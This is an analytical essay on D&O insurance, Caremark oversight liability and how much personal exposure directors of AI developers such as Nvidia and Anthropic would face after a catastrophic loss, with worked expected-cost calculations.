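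Insurers have begun to ask companies how they use AI, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a good answer lowers the premium. Underwriters usually meet companies under confidentiality agreements, and American companies do not have to publish their premiums.

If underwriters assessed an AI developer the way Baker and Griffith's interviewees assessed other companies, they would want to know more than whether it had a safety committee. They might ask how a safety researcher's warning reaches the board, whether executives' bonuses depend on releasing models quickly, and when the company last delayed a release for safety reasons. They would need technical help to judge the answers, and would face pressure to accept them if a competitor would sell the cover without asking.

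The warranty question could have more effect. Suppose a developer's directors learn that a new model may help criminals make weapons, and decide to raise their D&O cover from $100 million to $300 million. The insurers providing the extra $200 million might ask whether the company knows of anything likely to lead to a claim. If the company mentions the model, they will exclude claims about it. If the company conceals what it knows, they may later refuse to pay or try to rescind the policy. The question therefore makes it harder for directors to insure themselves against a danger they already know about, but doesn't help them discover one.

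AI could give insurers the kind of incentive Miazad describes for climate change. If one faulty model caused losses under property, liability and business policies at once, a large insurer could lose far more than its layer of the developer's D&O tower. But insurers may find it cheaper to exclude AI than to supervise the companies that build it. A broad exclusion would not reward directors for improving their oversight. A discount for a well-run safety programme would, but the insurer would have to learn enough about AI to tell whether a programme is well run.

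## Whether suits deter directors in ways that insurance does not cover

Insurance can pay a director's lawyers and her settlement, but a lawsuit can also take months of her time, put her emails in the newspapers and make other companies less willing to put her on their boards. If directors fear these losses enough, oversight suits could make them more careful even when insurers pay. There is some evidence that directors' careers and pay suffer after a failure at their company, but much less evidence that suits make companies safer.

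### How a suit could deter without a payout

In *A New Caremark Era*, Shapira (2021) makes the fullest case for this kind of deterrence. He accepts that directors almost never pay, but argues that suits cause them stress, embarrassment and damage to their reputations, none of which they can insure against. Each successful claim also leads large law firms to send their clients memos on how to avoid a similar one.

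Directors may also be more afraid of suits than they need to be. Black and colleagues found that the risk of paying out of pocket was far lower than many board members believed. Overestimating the risk may make a director more careful, at least until a lawyer explains the company's insurance to her.

Arlen (2023) argues in *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark* that the original *Caremark* decision gave boards that wanted to maximise profits a reason not to ask about violations. The decision let boards decide what to monitor, so a board could review policies and training without asking which violations the company had found. Breaking the law is often profitable, and directors must stop any violation they know about, so asking could lower profits.

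Arlen argues in *When Does Caremark Have Teeth?* that *Marchand* and later cases made it harder for directors to claim ignorance of "mission critical" legal risks. A board committee must take responsibility for the risk, managers must report suspected violations to the committee, and the directors must oversee the investigation themselves. Once managers have reported a suspected violation, the directors can no longer say they did not know about it.

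Arlen relies on the threat of personal liability to make directors follow these rules, and insurance weakens that threat. Her argument also applies only to illegal conduct. Shareholders must show that the board would have stopped the harm if it had known. Directors who discover lawbreaking must stop it, but they may knowingly accept a lawful business risk. Oversight suits therefore give boards little reason to monitor dangers that no law forbids, although Arlen thinks misleading customers about a serious danger could be the necessary violation.

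### Exposing what the board knew

After a scandal, customers and investors want to know whether the company made an isolated mistake or has deeper problems. Shapira argues that oversight suits help them find out, because plaintiffs look for evidence of who knew what and when. Courts had begun to let shareholders inspect directors' emails as well as board minutes before suing.

Blue Bell is one of Shapira's main examples. The company handled the publicity over its listeria outbreak well, and by 2016 it was again the fifth-largest ice cream maker in the United States. Shareholders then obtained internal documents, and after the *Marchand* ruling reporters returned to the story, this time emphasising the board's neglect of food safety. Facebook also received a second round of bad publicity when shareholders demanded its records on Cambridge Analytica. But Shapira's evidence for both examples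 is press coverage, which does not show that either company lost customers or that any director lost a position.

In March 2025 Delaware made this kind of exposure harder by limiting shareholders' inspection rights mainly to formal records, such as minutes and board papers. Shareholders can get emails only in special circumstances, such as when the company did not keep proper minutes. Before a suit, outsiders will therefore mostly see documents that lawyers helped write and expected someone to read.

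If a claim survives dismissal, plaintiffs can demand emails and question directors under oath. Blue Bell's directors were on trial eleven years after the outbreak. A board that keeps good records can often avoid this burden by winning an early dismissal. Once a case goes ahead, though, a director who pressed for better safety may spend as much time with lawyers as one who ignored safety.

### What happens to directors' careers

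*Reputation Incentives of Independent Directors* (2013) cites a 2012 survey in which directors named reputation as their greatest concern among non-financial risks. Most research on whether suits damage directors' reputations concerns securities fraud, and the results conflict.

Helland (2006), in *Reputational Penalties and the Merits of Class-Action Securities Litigation*, found that directors of companies accused of fraud held more board seats afterwards. He found a reputational penalty only after the largest quarter of settlements and in cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

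Fich and Shivdasani (2007), in *Financial fraud, director reputation, and shareholder wealth*, found that outside directors of companies sued for fraud lost a significant number of seats on other boards, although they were no more likely than usual to leave the sued company's board. They lost more seats when the allegations were severe or when they had greater responsibility for detecting fraud. The directors were more likely to lose seats at well-governed companies, and those companies' values tended to rise when the directors left.

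Outside directors of sued companies may lose pay from seats on other boards, which D&O insurance would not replace. The Conference Board's *Corporate Misconduct Can Cost Outside Directors Seats on Other Boards* (2010) describes a study of 113 companies that faced securities suits. Their outside directors held an average of 0.95 seats at other companies in the year before the suit and 0.47 three years after it. *Paying for Failure* (Dasgupta, Shao and Xia, 2025) puts outside directors' average pay at about $287,000 a year. At that rate, losing 0.48 of a seat would cost a director about $138,000 a year. However, the Conference Board gives no equivalent figure for directors whose companies were not sued, and some directors of the sued companies would have retired from other boards anyway.

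A larger study, by Brochet and Srinivasan, includes a comparison group. Traficanti (2014), in *Accountability of Independent Directors*, gives the final sample as 805 companies sued between 1996 and 2010, with 5,461 independent directors, and a matching group of companies that were not sued. Plaintiffs named only 11% of the independent directors as defendants. The D&O Diary's *Outside Director Accountability* (2013), which summarises an earlier version covering 921 suits, reports that shareholders withheld more votes from these directors (5.47%) than from directors in the comparison group. Directors rarely lose their seats over a protest vote that small, but named directors were also more likely than their colleagues to leave the board within two years.

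The strength of the case seems to matter too. Baum, Bohn and Chakraborty (2007) found that more outside directors left after a securities suit settled than after a court dismissed one, and that the outcome mattered more at companies with large outside shareholders or many institutional investors.

These results may not carry over to oversight suits. Plaintiffs in securities suits usually name only a few directors, which suggests that someone thinks those directors were at fault, whereas oversight suits usually name most or all of the board, so being named is weaker evidence of any one director's fault. Oversight suits also tend to follow disasters that would have hurt the directors' reputations even if nobody had sued. To isolate the effect of a suit, researchers would need to compare boards that had similar disasters, only some of which led to suits. However, an oversight claim that survives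 dismissal alleges that directors knowingly neglected the main job for which other companies might hire them.

### Lower pay after violations and recalls

The best evidence in cases other than fraud comes from Dasgupta and colleagues, who examined outside directors' pay after four kinds of corporate failure. They compared the three years before each event with the three years after, using boards in the same industry that had no such event as a control group.

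| Failure | Cases studied | Effect on outside directors' pay |
|---|---|---|
| Major environmental violation | 362, from 2000 to 2021 | 14.8% lower |
| Major recall of food, drugs or medical devices | 31, from 2000 to 2012 | 13.7% lower |
| False accounts | 42, from 2000 to 2009 | Lower only for members of the audit or nominating committees |
| Cyberattack | 152, from 2005 to 2021 | No significant change in total pay |

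The pay penalty for environmental violations was about $42,000 a year per director. Pay was rising quickly over the period, so some directors may have received smaller increases rather than cuts. Boards set their own pay, and Dasgupta and colleagues think directors accepted less partly to avoid criticism and lawsuits over their pay. After environmental violations, shareholders did not vote against more directors, and directors were no more likely to leave.

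Companies that had committed environmental violations also released less toxic pollution afterwards. Other companies that shared a director with them cut directors' pay by about 11%, and those in the same industry reduced their pollution markedly. This suggests that boards learn of failures at other companies, and that this can change how their own companies act as well as their paperwork.

But regulators brought these cases, not shareholders' lawyers. A regulator can order a factory to pollute less, so emissions might have fallen even if the directors had kept all their pay. The study shows that an oversight failure can cost outside directors money that insurance does not replace, but not whether a derivative suit would add to that loss.

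### Changes on paper and changes in safety

After *Marchand* and the rulings that followed it, law firms told boards to review their compliance systems regularly and to record the discussion in their minutes. Jane Goldstein, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told Shapira that directors used to leave record-keeping to the lawyers but now often asked how to document discussions about compliance.

This shows that directors noticed the new cases. It is weaker evidence that they learned about more dangers, and it comes from people who sell compliance advice. Shapira wrote in 2021 that it was too early to measure the cases' costs and benefits, but he expects better records to help, because a board that must show it discussed a risk has to put that risk on the agenda and ask managers for information. That is plausible for a board like Blue Bell's, but a board that already receives a safety report every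 quarter may only record its discussions in more detail.

Derivative suits lead to changes in boards. Erickson found that suits in federal courts commonly ended in governance reforms, including changes to the number of independent directors. *Derivative Lawsuits as a Corporate Governance Mechanism* (Ferris, Jandik and colleagues, 2007) found that the proportion of outside directors rose around the time of such suits.

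More independent boards may in turn make workplaces safer. In 2003 the main American stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024) reports that work-related injuries and illnesses then fell by 9% at companies that had to change their boards, relative to others. Derivative suits may not have the same effect, because the exchanges' rule forced large changes on many companies at once, while a suit might add one or two outside directors to a single board.

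Companies can also reduce their legal risk without improving oversight. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (2019) describes a study in which some companies apparently tried to improve oversight by changing who sat on their compensation committees, while others reduced directors' pay and insider trading, both of which can provoke lawsuits.

### Boeing after the settlement

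Most of the reforms in Boeing's 2021 settlement, such as regular safety reports to the board, were to last four years, so they were still in force when the door plug blew out in January 2024. Workers had left out four bolts without anyone noticing, even though more safety reports were reaching the board. In February 2024, an expert panel convened by the Federal Aviation Administration reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

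Such reports did help the directors in court. The August 2026 dismissal of the door-plug suit depended on the board's regular monitoring, not on whether the aircraft had become safer. Reforms like those shareholders had won in the first suit therefore made the second harder to bring.

Reforms can also hurt directors in court. After the second 737 MAX crash in 2019, Boeing's board set up a committee on aircraft safety, and in 2021 the court took this as a sign that the board had not monitored safety properly before. Shapira (2025), in *Conceptualizing Caremark*, warns that such reasoning discourages improvements. In his second example, Walmart agreed to improve its controls on opioid sales, and shareholders then used the agreement against its directors. A board negotiating with a regulator might rather offer a larger fine, which shareholders pay, than promise reforms that plaintiffs could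 quote. The 2026 ruling gives boards a reason to reform anyway, since a new committee may help directors defend their later conduct.

Boeing had a serious safety failure after adopting such reforms, but the reforms may still have prevented other accidents. The door plug failure was a manufacturing error, while the MAX crashes involved a flawed design, so the reforms could have reduced one kind of risk without reducing the other. A perfect safety record after 2022 would have been just as hard to credit to the suit, because regulators, prosecutors and airlines were also demanding improvements, and Boeing had created the safety committee two years before the settlement.

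### The case for keeping liability low

In a policy article, Black and colleagues argue that a system in which outside directors almost never pay is justifiable in countries where reputation and other pressures already give directors reasonable incentives to be vigilant. Their argument therefore depends partly on the mixed evidence about directors' careers.

The main argument for low liability is that a part-time director is paid little compared with what she could lose. Suppose she earns $287,000 a year from a board seat and has $20 million in savings. If she had a 1.5% chance each year of losing all her savings in a suit, her average loss would be $300,000 a year, more than her pay. Capable people with savings would be among the first to refuse. Those who accepted might turn down projects that shareholders would want, because they would share the losses from a failure but get little of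 the profit from a success.

Supporters of this view often point to *Smith v. Van Gorkom*. Trans Union's directors had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without a written valuation, but at nearly 50% above the market price. If directors could be liable after getting shareholders such a large premium, few could feel safe. Delaware soon responded by allowing exculpation clauses. Black and colleagues see a wider pattern: markets and politicians restore directors' protection whenever something threatens it. The 2025 limits on inspection rights may be another example, although legislators were also worried about companies leaving Delaware.

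The episode is weaker evidence about oversight liability. *Van Gorkom* made an existing insurance crisis worse, so it was not the only cause of the higher premiums or the difficulty of finding directors. The ruling also imposed liability for carelessness, which exculpation clauses now cover. A director cannot be sure of avoiding every careless mistake, but she can usually avoid bad faith by making an honest effort to monitor the company's main risks.

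That protection depends on how well courts can recognise an honest effort. Shapira considers hindsight the greatest danger of the newer oversight cases. Lawyers with thousands of internal documents can nearly always find a warning that looks obvious after a plane has crashed, and a judge who knows about the crash may struggle to imagine how the warning looked beforehand. Even a conscientious director might therefore worry about being found liable.

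*Van Gorkom* also shows how boards can respond to liability with paperwork. After the ruling, directors selling a company began routinely buying fairness opinions, in which an investment bank states that the price is fair. A fairness opinion gave directors better evidence that they had taken care, whether or not it led to a better price.

### When the public bears the loss

Shareholders receive the profits from a risky decision, but they may not bear most of the losses if it causes a very large disaster. The usual argument against making boards too cautious assumes that they do. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can launch a product that will earn it $2 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their average loss is $1 billion and the launch looks profitable. The average harm, however, is $5 billion, of which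 the company could pay for only $1 billion. Directors who rejected the launch for fear of liability would therefore benefit the public, even if their shareholders thought them too cautious.

For this reason, Arlen argues that oversight duties should protect society as well as shareholders, even when breaking the law is profitable. But she rejects making directors liable whenever the company does wrong, because they would spend too much on prevention and have a reason to resist detecting and reporting violations. She doubts that a negligence standard would work either, because courts lack the information to judge whether a board has done enough. She would keep the bad faith requirement but give directors more specific duties to find out about serious violations.

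The worry that suits will drive away good directors still applies when the public is at risk, since a company with a dangerous product needs capable directors more than most. But that worry is a poor reason to protect directors who knowingly neglect the danger, because the company would be no worse off without them.

Even if such directors had to pay, they would owe damages only for the company's loss, not for harm that the company could not afford to pay for. Under a traditional approach that Shapira criticises, courts would also subtract whatever the company gained by breaking the law. If the company made $3 billion by ignoring a safety rule and later paid $2 billion in fines, the directors would owe nothing.

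## What a director of an AI company could still have to pay

A director's remaining exposure depends mostly on how much Side A cover her company has. American companies seldom publish that amount. Nvidia's limit became known in November 2026, when a scandal led journalists to ask who would pay for the resulting lawsuits.

### Nvidia's $950 million of cover

Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips. Its founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive on November 12 after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China in breach of export controls, and whether the former executive was a Chinese spy, which China denies. Nvidia lost $573 billion in market value that week, according to The Korea Daily's *Nvidia Shareholder Lawsuit* (2026).

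Claims Journal's *Nvidia's Insurance Protects Board But Not Company Coffers From Litigation* (2026) cites a report in the trade publication The Insurer that Nvidia's directors and officers had up to $950 million of cover, while the company had none for its own liability in securities suits. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia exposed to massive lawsuits following CEO ouster* cites a lower figure, $900 million, which two people who knew the policy gave the Financial Times. They said the cover was all Side A, from insurers including Beazley, AIG and Chubb. Either figure is more than three times Boeing's Side A cover.

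Few large companies go without Sides B and C. Nvidia, which has more than $50 billion in cash, is an exception. Rik Goyton, an insurance broker, told reporters that Nvidia had probably seen no value in paying insurers to take on risks it could bear itself.

For the directors, $950 million of Side A cover is worth much more than $950 million of cover shared with the company, because Nvidia's own securities settlement cannot use it up. But the directors share it with the officers, so Huang could claim on the same policies if he owed investors money and Nvidia did not indemnify him. Joel Fleming, a lawyer who represents shareholders, said Huang's exposure in the securities suit was theoretically much larger than $950 million, but he expected investors to pursue the company first.

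Without Side C coverage, a derivative claim could also be larger. If Nvidia paid $3 billion of its own money to settle with investors, shareholders could add that sum to the loss they blame on the directors. The Side A insurers might then reimburse Nvidia for part of it through a derivative settlement.

### The suits against Nvidia's board

An investor filed the first derivative suit on November 11 in federal court in California. The complaint accuses the board of failing to oversee the company, ignoring concerns about Megaspeed and waiting too long to investigate Huang's relationship. Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* reports that directors and executives are also accused of making $2 billion from insider trading. Insurers generally refuse to cover the return of personal profits, so the $950 million may be little help against that claim.

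Another shareholder brought a derivative suit on November 18 over allegedly misleading filings and proxy statements (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others*). Five days later the board reinstated Huang. President Trump had urged it to, and a committee of independent directors was still investigating (Hals, 2026, *Nvidia and Board Still Face Legal Risks After Jensen Huang's Return*). On December 4 an investor sued the directors for bringing Huang back before the investigation ended (Rao, 2026, *Nvidia board faces investor lawsuit over Jensen Huang's return*).

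Trump said that Huang posed no risk to national security, and legal experts told Hals that his statement could help the directors' defence. The rehiring was also a business decision, which courts usually respect if the directors were informed and independent. But the board acted before the investigation ended, so plaintiffs can argue that it was not informed.

The claim about Megaspeed is closer to an ordinary oversight suit because export controls are binding law. Shareholders can allege that the board ignored signs of illegality, which is easier than suing over a danger that no law forbids. LaCroix (2026), in *Nvidia, Geopolitics, Export Controls, and D&O Risk*, cites a similar suit that Applied Materials shareholders brought in the Delaware Court of Chancery in October. All of these cases were at most two months old in early December, and none concerns harm caused by an AI model.

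### What Anthropic and other developers disclose

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed on October 26, 2026 to sell shares to the public. It warned investors that one insurer, or the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also warned that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to the filing as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026).

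This warning is about the company's own liability, for example to people its models injure. Companies insure that liability and their directors' liability under different policies, usually with separate limits. A shortage of cover for the company does not reduce the directors' cover, but it can enlarge the claim against them. If a disaster cost a developer $20 billion in damages and fines and its liability insurers paid $1 billion, shareholders could sue the directors over the remaining $19 billion.

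Anthropic has already had a much smaller shortfall, when its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Sellers adds that the filing discloses rising D&O costs and uncapped indemnities. Technology companies often give customers such indemnities, which would add to the company's loss after a disaster. Even an uncapped indemnity for directors would not cover a derivative settlement, because Delaware law would prevent Anthropic from paying it for them.

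Selling shares to the public will expose Anthropic's directors to section 11 claims like those against WorldCom's board. The warnings in the company's filing could help the directors defend against such claims, since investors could hardly say that it had hidden the possibility of a catastrophe. But the same warnings could hurt the directors in an oversight suit. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that it might delay or withhold a model that needed more testing. Its directors therefore could not easily argue that they didn't know safety was central to the business, or that nobody expected them to ask about test results.

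Less information is available about other developers' cover. Meta's insurers paid $190 million to settle its privacy suit, so its directors must have had at least that much. SpaceX's directors may need less because the Texas rules are more generous to them. Google and OpenAI do not have to publish their limits. The insurance broker Gallagher warns that some fast-growing private companies buy little D&O insurance relative to their valuations, since private companies face fewer securities suits. Nvidia's $950 million is therefore probably a high assumption for an AI developer's cover.

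### Ten directors and a very large loss

The following cases assume a Delaware company with $950 million of Side A cover and ten outside directors, each worth $20 million. They also assume that the company pays the directors' lawyers while it is solvent, and that the directors split any shortfall equally.

Boeing's insurers paid $237.5 million after a $20 billion loss, or about 1.2% of it. If plaintiffs always settled for that percentage, a $20 billion loss would use a quarter of the directors' cover, and they would pay nothing themselves. An $80 billion loss would use all of it. After a $100 billion loss, the settlement would be about $1.19 billion, which is $237.5 million above the limit. Each director's share of that excess would be nearly $24 million, more than she owns.

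The percentage comes from one case, and the largest oversight settlements do not seem to grow in proportion to losses. Boeing's settlement was also 43% of its D&O insurance. If a company with $950 million of insurance settled for the same percentage, the settlement would be about $410 million however large the loss, and the directors would pay nothing.

The table shows how the result changes if the settlement or the insurance is different. In the insolvency row, legal fees use up $50 million of the cover, and investors' claims against the directors use up another $200 million.

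| Case | Cover left | Each director pays after a $20bn loss | Each director pays after a $100bn loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement at 1.2% of the loss | $950m | Nothing | $20m |
| The same, but never above the limit | $950m | Nothing | Nothing |
| Settlement at 1.2%, company insolvent | $700m | Nothing | $20m |
| Settlement at 1.2%, AI exclusion in every policy | None | $20m | $20m |
| Judgment for the whole loss | $950m or none | $20m | $20m |

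**Settlement at the limit.** A strong claim would most likely end this way. If plaintiffs turned down $950 million and went to trial, they could recover at most $1.15 billion, because the directors' combined savings would add no more than $200 million. With a 20% chance of winning, they would recover an average of only $230 million, before trial costs. They would need about an 83% chance of winning to do better by refusing the settlement.

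**Insolvency.** With $700 million left, the cover would run out at a loss of about $59 billion instead of $80 billion. A trustee would have the same reason as shareholders to accept the insurance money, but some plaintiffs also want to punish the board, as WorldCom's did. A company with large cash reserves can still become insolvent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. If a disaster stopped most of its sales, such a company might be unable to pay its suppliers long before victims and regulators made their claims.

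**An AI exclusion.** If every Side A policy contained a broad exclusion, the directors would have to fund even a modest settlement themselves. The $20 million in the table is probably too high, because nobody would expect ten people who own $200 million to agree to pay $237.5 million. If the plaintiffs had a 20% chance of winning and would spend $30 million on a trial, as assumed earlier, a settlement between $10 million and $40 million, or $1 million to $4 million per director, would leave both sides better off than a trial would on average. WorldCom's outside directors paid about $2 million each.

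A captive insurer could fill this gap, but only if the company had put enough money into it before the disaster.

If a court made a final finding of bad faith against ten directors and awarded $20 billion, each would owe about $1.9 billion after the insurers had paid their full limit. They would lose everything whether or not the finding triggered the conduct exclusion. The exclusion matters for a smaller judgment. If the court awarded $500 million, directors with valid cover would pay nothing, while directors without it would owe $50 million each and might also have to repay the company for their legal fees.

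### The expected cost of a year on the board

These cases show what a director could lose but not how likely she is to lose it. A rough estimate of her expected cost in one year is:

*D × S × F × the lesser of W and X*

- D is the chance of a disaster that year.
- S is the chance that an oversight suit over it ends in a settlement or judgment for money.
- F is the chance that the insurance then fails to pay all of it.
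- W is her wealth, and X is her share of the shortfall.

Each probability is the chance of an event given that the earlier events have happened. If D is 1%, S is 20%, F is 2% and she would lose all of her $20 million, her expected cost is 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.02 × $20 million, or $800 a year.

D is a guess because there is no record of AI disasters from which to estimate it. As for S, most oversight suits are dismissed, but a major disaster may improve the plaintiffs' odds. The board's conduct probably matters more than which judge hears the case. Morgan Zurn, the judge who had let the main 737 MAX claim proceed, dismissed the door-plug suit, according to Nelles, Traps and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*.

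Klausner and colleagues found two rates at which outside directors paid in securities settlements, and the 2% for F matches the higher one. But those were mostly ordinary cases, and insurance cover is much more likely to fail after a $100 billion loss. If F were 50%, the expected cost would be $20,000.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the answer. The most important input is therefore the one that could be furthest from its assumed value. Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the others as in the $800 example.

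| Input | Assumed value | Plausible range | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster | 1% | 0.1% to 5% | $80 to $4,000 |
| Chance that the suit succeeds | 20% | 5% to 50% | $200 to $2,000 |
| Chance that cover fails | 2% | 0.5% to 100% | $200 to $40,000 |
| Her payment if cover fails | $20m | $1m to $20m | $40 to $800 |

Of the inputs, the chance that cover fails has the widest range, because cover would certainly fail if every policy in the tower had an AI exclusion. A director can also learn more about this input than about any other, by having a lawyer read the policies.

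An outside director earns about $287,000 a year on average, so an expected cost of $800 is roughly one day's pay. If every policy had an AI exclusion, the expected cost would be $40,000, or 14% of her pay. If she also assumed a 5% chance of disaster and a 50% chance that the suit succeeded, it would reach $500,000, and she would be better off refusing the seat.

The average loss understates how much people fear losing everything. In the $800 example, a director has a 1 in 25,000 chance of that each year, which most people would ignore. Under a complete AI exclusion, the chance is 1 in 500 each year, or about 2% over ten years. Many people would pay far more than the average loss of $40,000 a year to avoid that risk, so directors who understand their policies have a strong reason to oppose such an exclusion.

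Deterrence depends on how much a director can save by acting differently. If she persuades the board to spend more on testing and this halves the chance of disaster, her expected cost falls by $400 a year. The company saves an average of $100 million a year if the disaster would have cost it $20 billion. If she instead makes sure the minutes record every discussion of safety, and this cuts the chance of a successful suit from 20% to 5%, she saves $600 a year. A director thinking only of her own money would therefore gain more from better minutes than from better testing, though good oversight may achieve both.

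### Why exposure stops growing

A director cannot pay more than she owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and the ¥13 trillion award against TEPCO's former executives was an extreme example. Insurance adds a second limit, because she pays nothing until the cover runs out. Using the same ten directors, $950 million of cover and settlements at 1.2% of the loss, her own payment would be:

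| Company's loss | Settlement | Her share above the cover | She pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50bn | $594m | Nothing | Nothing |
| $80bn | $950m | Nothing | Nothing |
| $90bn | $1.07bn | $11.9m | $11.9m |
| $100bn | $1.19bn | $23.8m | $20m |
| $1tn | $11.9bn | $1.09bn | $20m |

If the loss is below $80 billion, the insurers pay everything. Above that, the director pays more as the loss grows, until at about $97 billion she has nothing left to pay with. Doubling the cover would raise the $80 billion threshold to $160 billion but wouldn't change the most she could pay.

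The threat of liability therefore gives her no financial reason to prefer a $100 billion disaster to a $1 trillion one. This could matter once a disaster has begun. For example, a developer's model might be helping criminals attack power grids, and the board could withdraw it at once or wait a week for a software fix. A director who already expects to lose all her savings would lose no more money by waiting. Her lawyers would still tell her to act, because ignoring a warning at that stage would be strong evidence of bad faith.

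The most a director could lose also depends on personal wealth. A professor with $1 million in savings has less at stake than a retired banker with $50 million, although both have the same vote. Appointing independent experts to an AI company's board may improve its decisions for other reasons, but it can reduce the amount of personal savings at risk in a lawsuit.

### Founders and other large shareholders

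A director who owns shares in her company loses money when the share price falls, whether or not anyone sues, and D&O insurance does not cover that loss. Nvidia's shares fell about 12.8% in the week of Huang's resignation. An outside director with $2 million in shares would have lost about $256,000 on paper, 320 times the expected yearly cost in the $800 example. Someone who owned 1% of the company would have lost $5.7 billion. The shares rose sharply when Huang returned, so part of the loss was temporary.

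A founder's shares should therefore give her far more reason to be careful than lawsuits do, but they also reward her for taking risks. Suppose she owns 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, and releasing a new model without further tests has a 99% chance of adding $50 billion to the company's value and a 1% chance of destroying the company. Weighted by these odds, she gains about $2.5 billion from success and loses $500 million from failure, so releasing the model makes her about $2 billion richer on average.

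The threat of a lawsuit would hardly change the decisions of a director who holds nearly all her wealth in the company's shares, because a disaster would wipe out their value before a court could order her to pay.

An outside director with $1 million of shares and $20 million of other savings faces the same choice on a smaller scale. On average, she gains $49,500 from the chance of success and loses $10,000 on her shares from the chance of failure, so the release is worth $39,500 to her before liability. With insurance, her expected liability is $800, which would not change her decision. If every policy had an AI exclusion, it would be $40,000, and she would be slightly better off voting to wait for the tests.

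Neither calculation includes harm to the public that the company could not pay for.

Founders with large fortunes outside the company are in a different position, because plaintiffs can collect from them. If one of the ten directors had $10 billion, the plaintiffs in the $100 billion case could recover the whole $237.5 million shortfall from her, provided they proved she had acted in bad faith. They would therefore have much more reason to reject a settlement at the insurance limit. The other directors might benefit if she paid for everyone, but they might have to go through a trial if she refused. Zuckerberg's case shows that insurers may still pay the whole settlement.

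Founders' voting power can also differ greatly from their financial stake. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders will receive a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Because the share has no economic rights, the founders' financial incentives depend on how many ordinary shares they own. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Mowshowitz nevertheless expects the founders largely to run the company for as long as enough of them stay. If so, a derivative suit may matter least to the people with the most influence over Anthropic's risks.

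### Checking a real programme

A director can ask the company for its policies and have her own lawyer read them. Outsiders usually cannot, and even for Nvidia they have little more than the limit and the type of cover. Anyone with access to the documents should take these steps, in roughly this order:

1. Find out which state's law governs what the company may pay, then read its charter, its bylaws and the director's indemnification agreement.
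2. Note the Side A limit separately from any shared cover, and ask how many directors and officers it protects. If the company has only a combined policy, subtract what a securities settlement and everyone's lawyers could use up first.
3. Read every layer for exclusions, including the endorsements at the back. At an AI developer, the most important are those for AI, bodily injury and professional services.
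4. Check that the insured-versus-insured exclusion exempts derivative suits and suits by a bankruptcy trustee. National Law Review also recommends checking whether the definition of "loss" includes the remedies that derivative plaintiffs usually seek, and how the insurer would divide a payment between covered and uncovered claims.
5. Compare the company's cash with the payments it has promised to make over the next few years, and confirm that the Side A insurers would pay if it became insolvent.
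6. Ask which claims and warnings the company has already reported. Nvidia's insurers, for example, might treat all the suits over Megaspeed as one claim, in which case they would all draw on the same year's limit.
7. Divide the Side A limit by 1.2% to see how large a loss it could cover at Boeing's ratio. The answer is about $80 billion for Nvidia. A company with $35 million, the median total limit in Baldwin's survey, could cover a loss of only about $3 billion even if the whole limit were Side A.
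8. Calculate the expected yearly cost with her own wealth, once with the policies as they stand and once on the assumption that they pay nothing. If the second figure is close to her pay, she should find out exactly what could make the cover fail.
9. Get a price for more Side A cover before the next renewal. Gallagher says that Side A policies with difference-in-conditions terms generally cost less than combined ones, and insurers are much more likely to sell extra cover before a safety warning reaches the board than after it.
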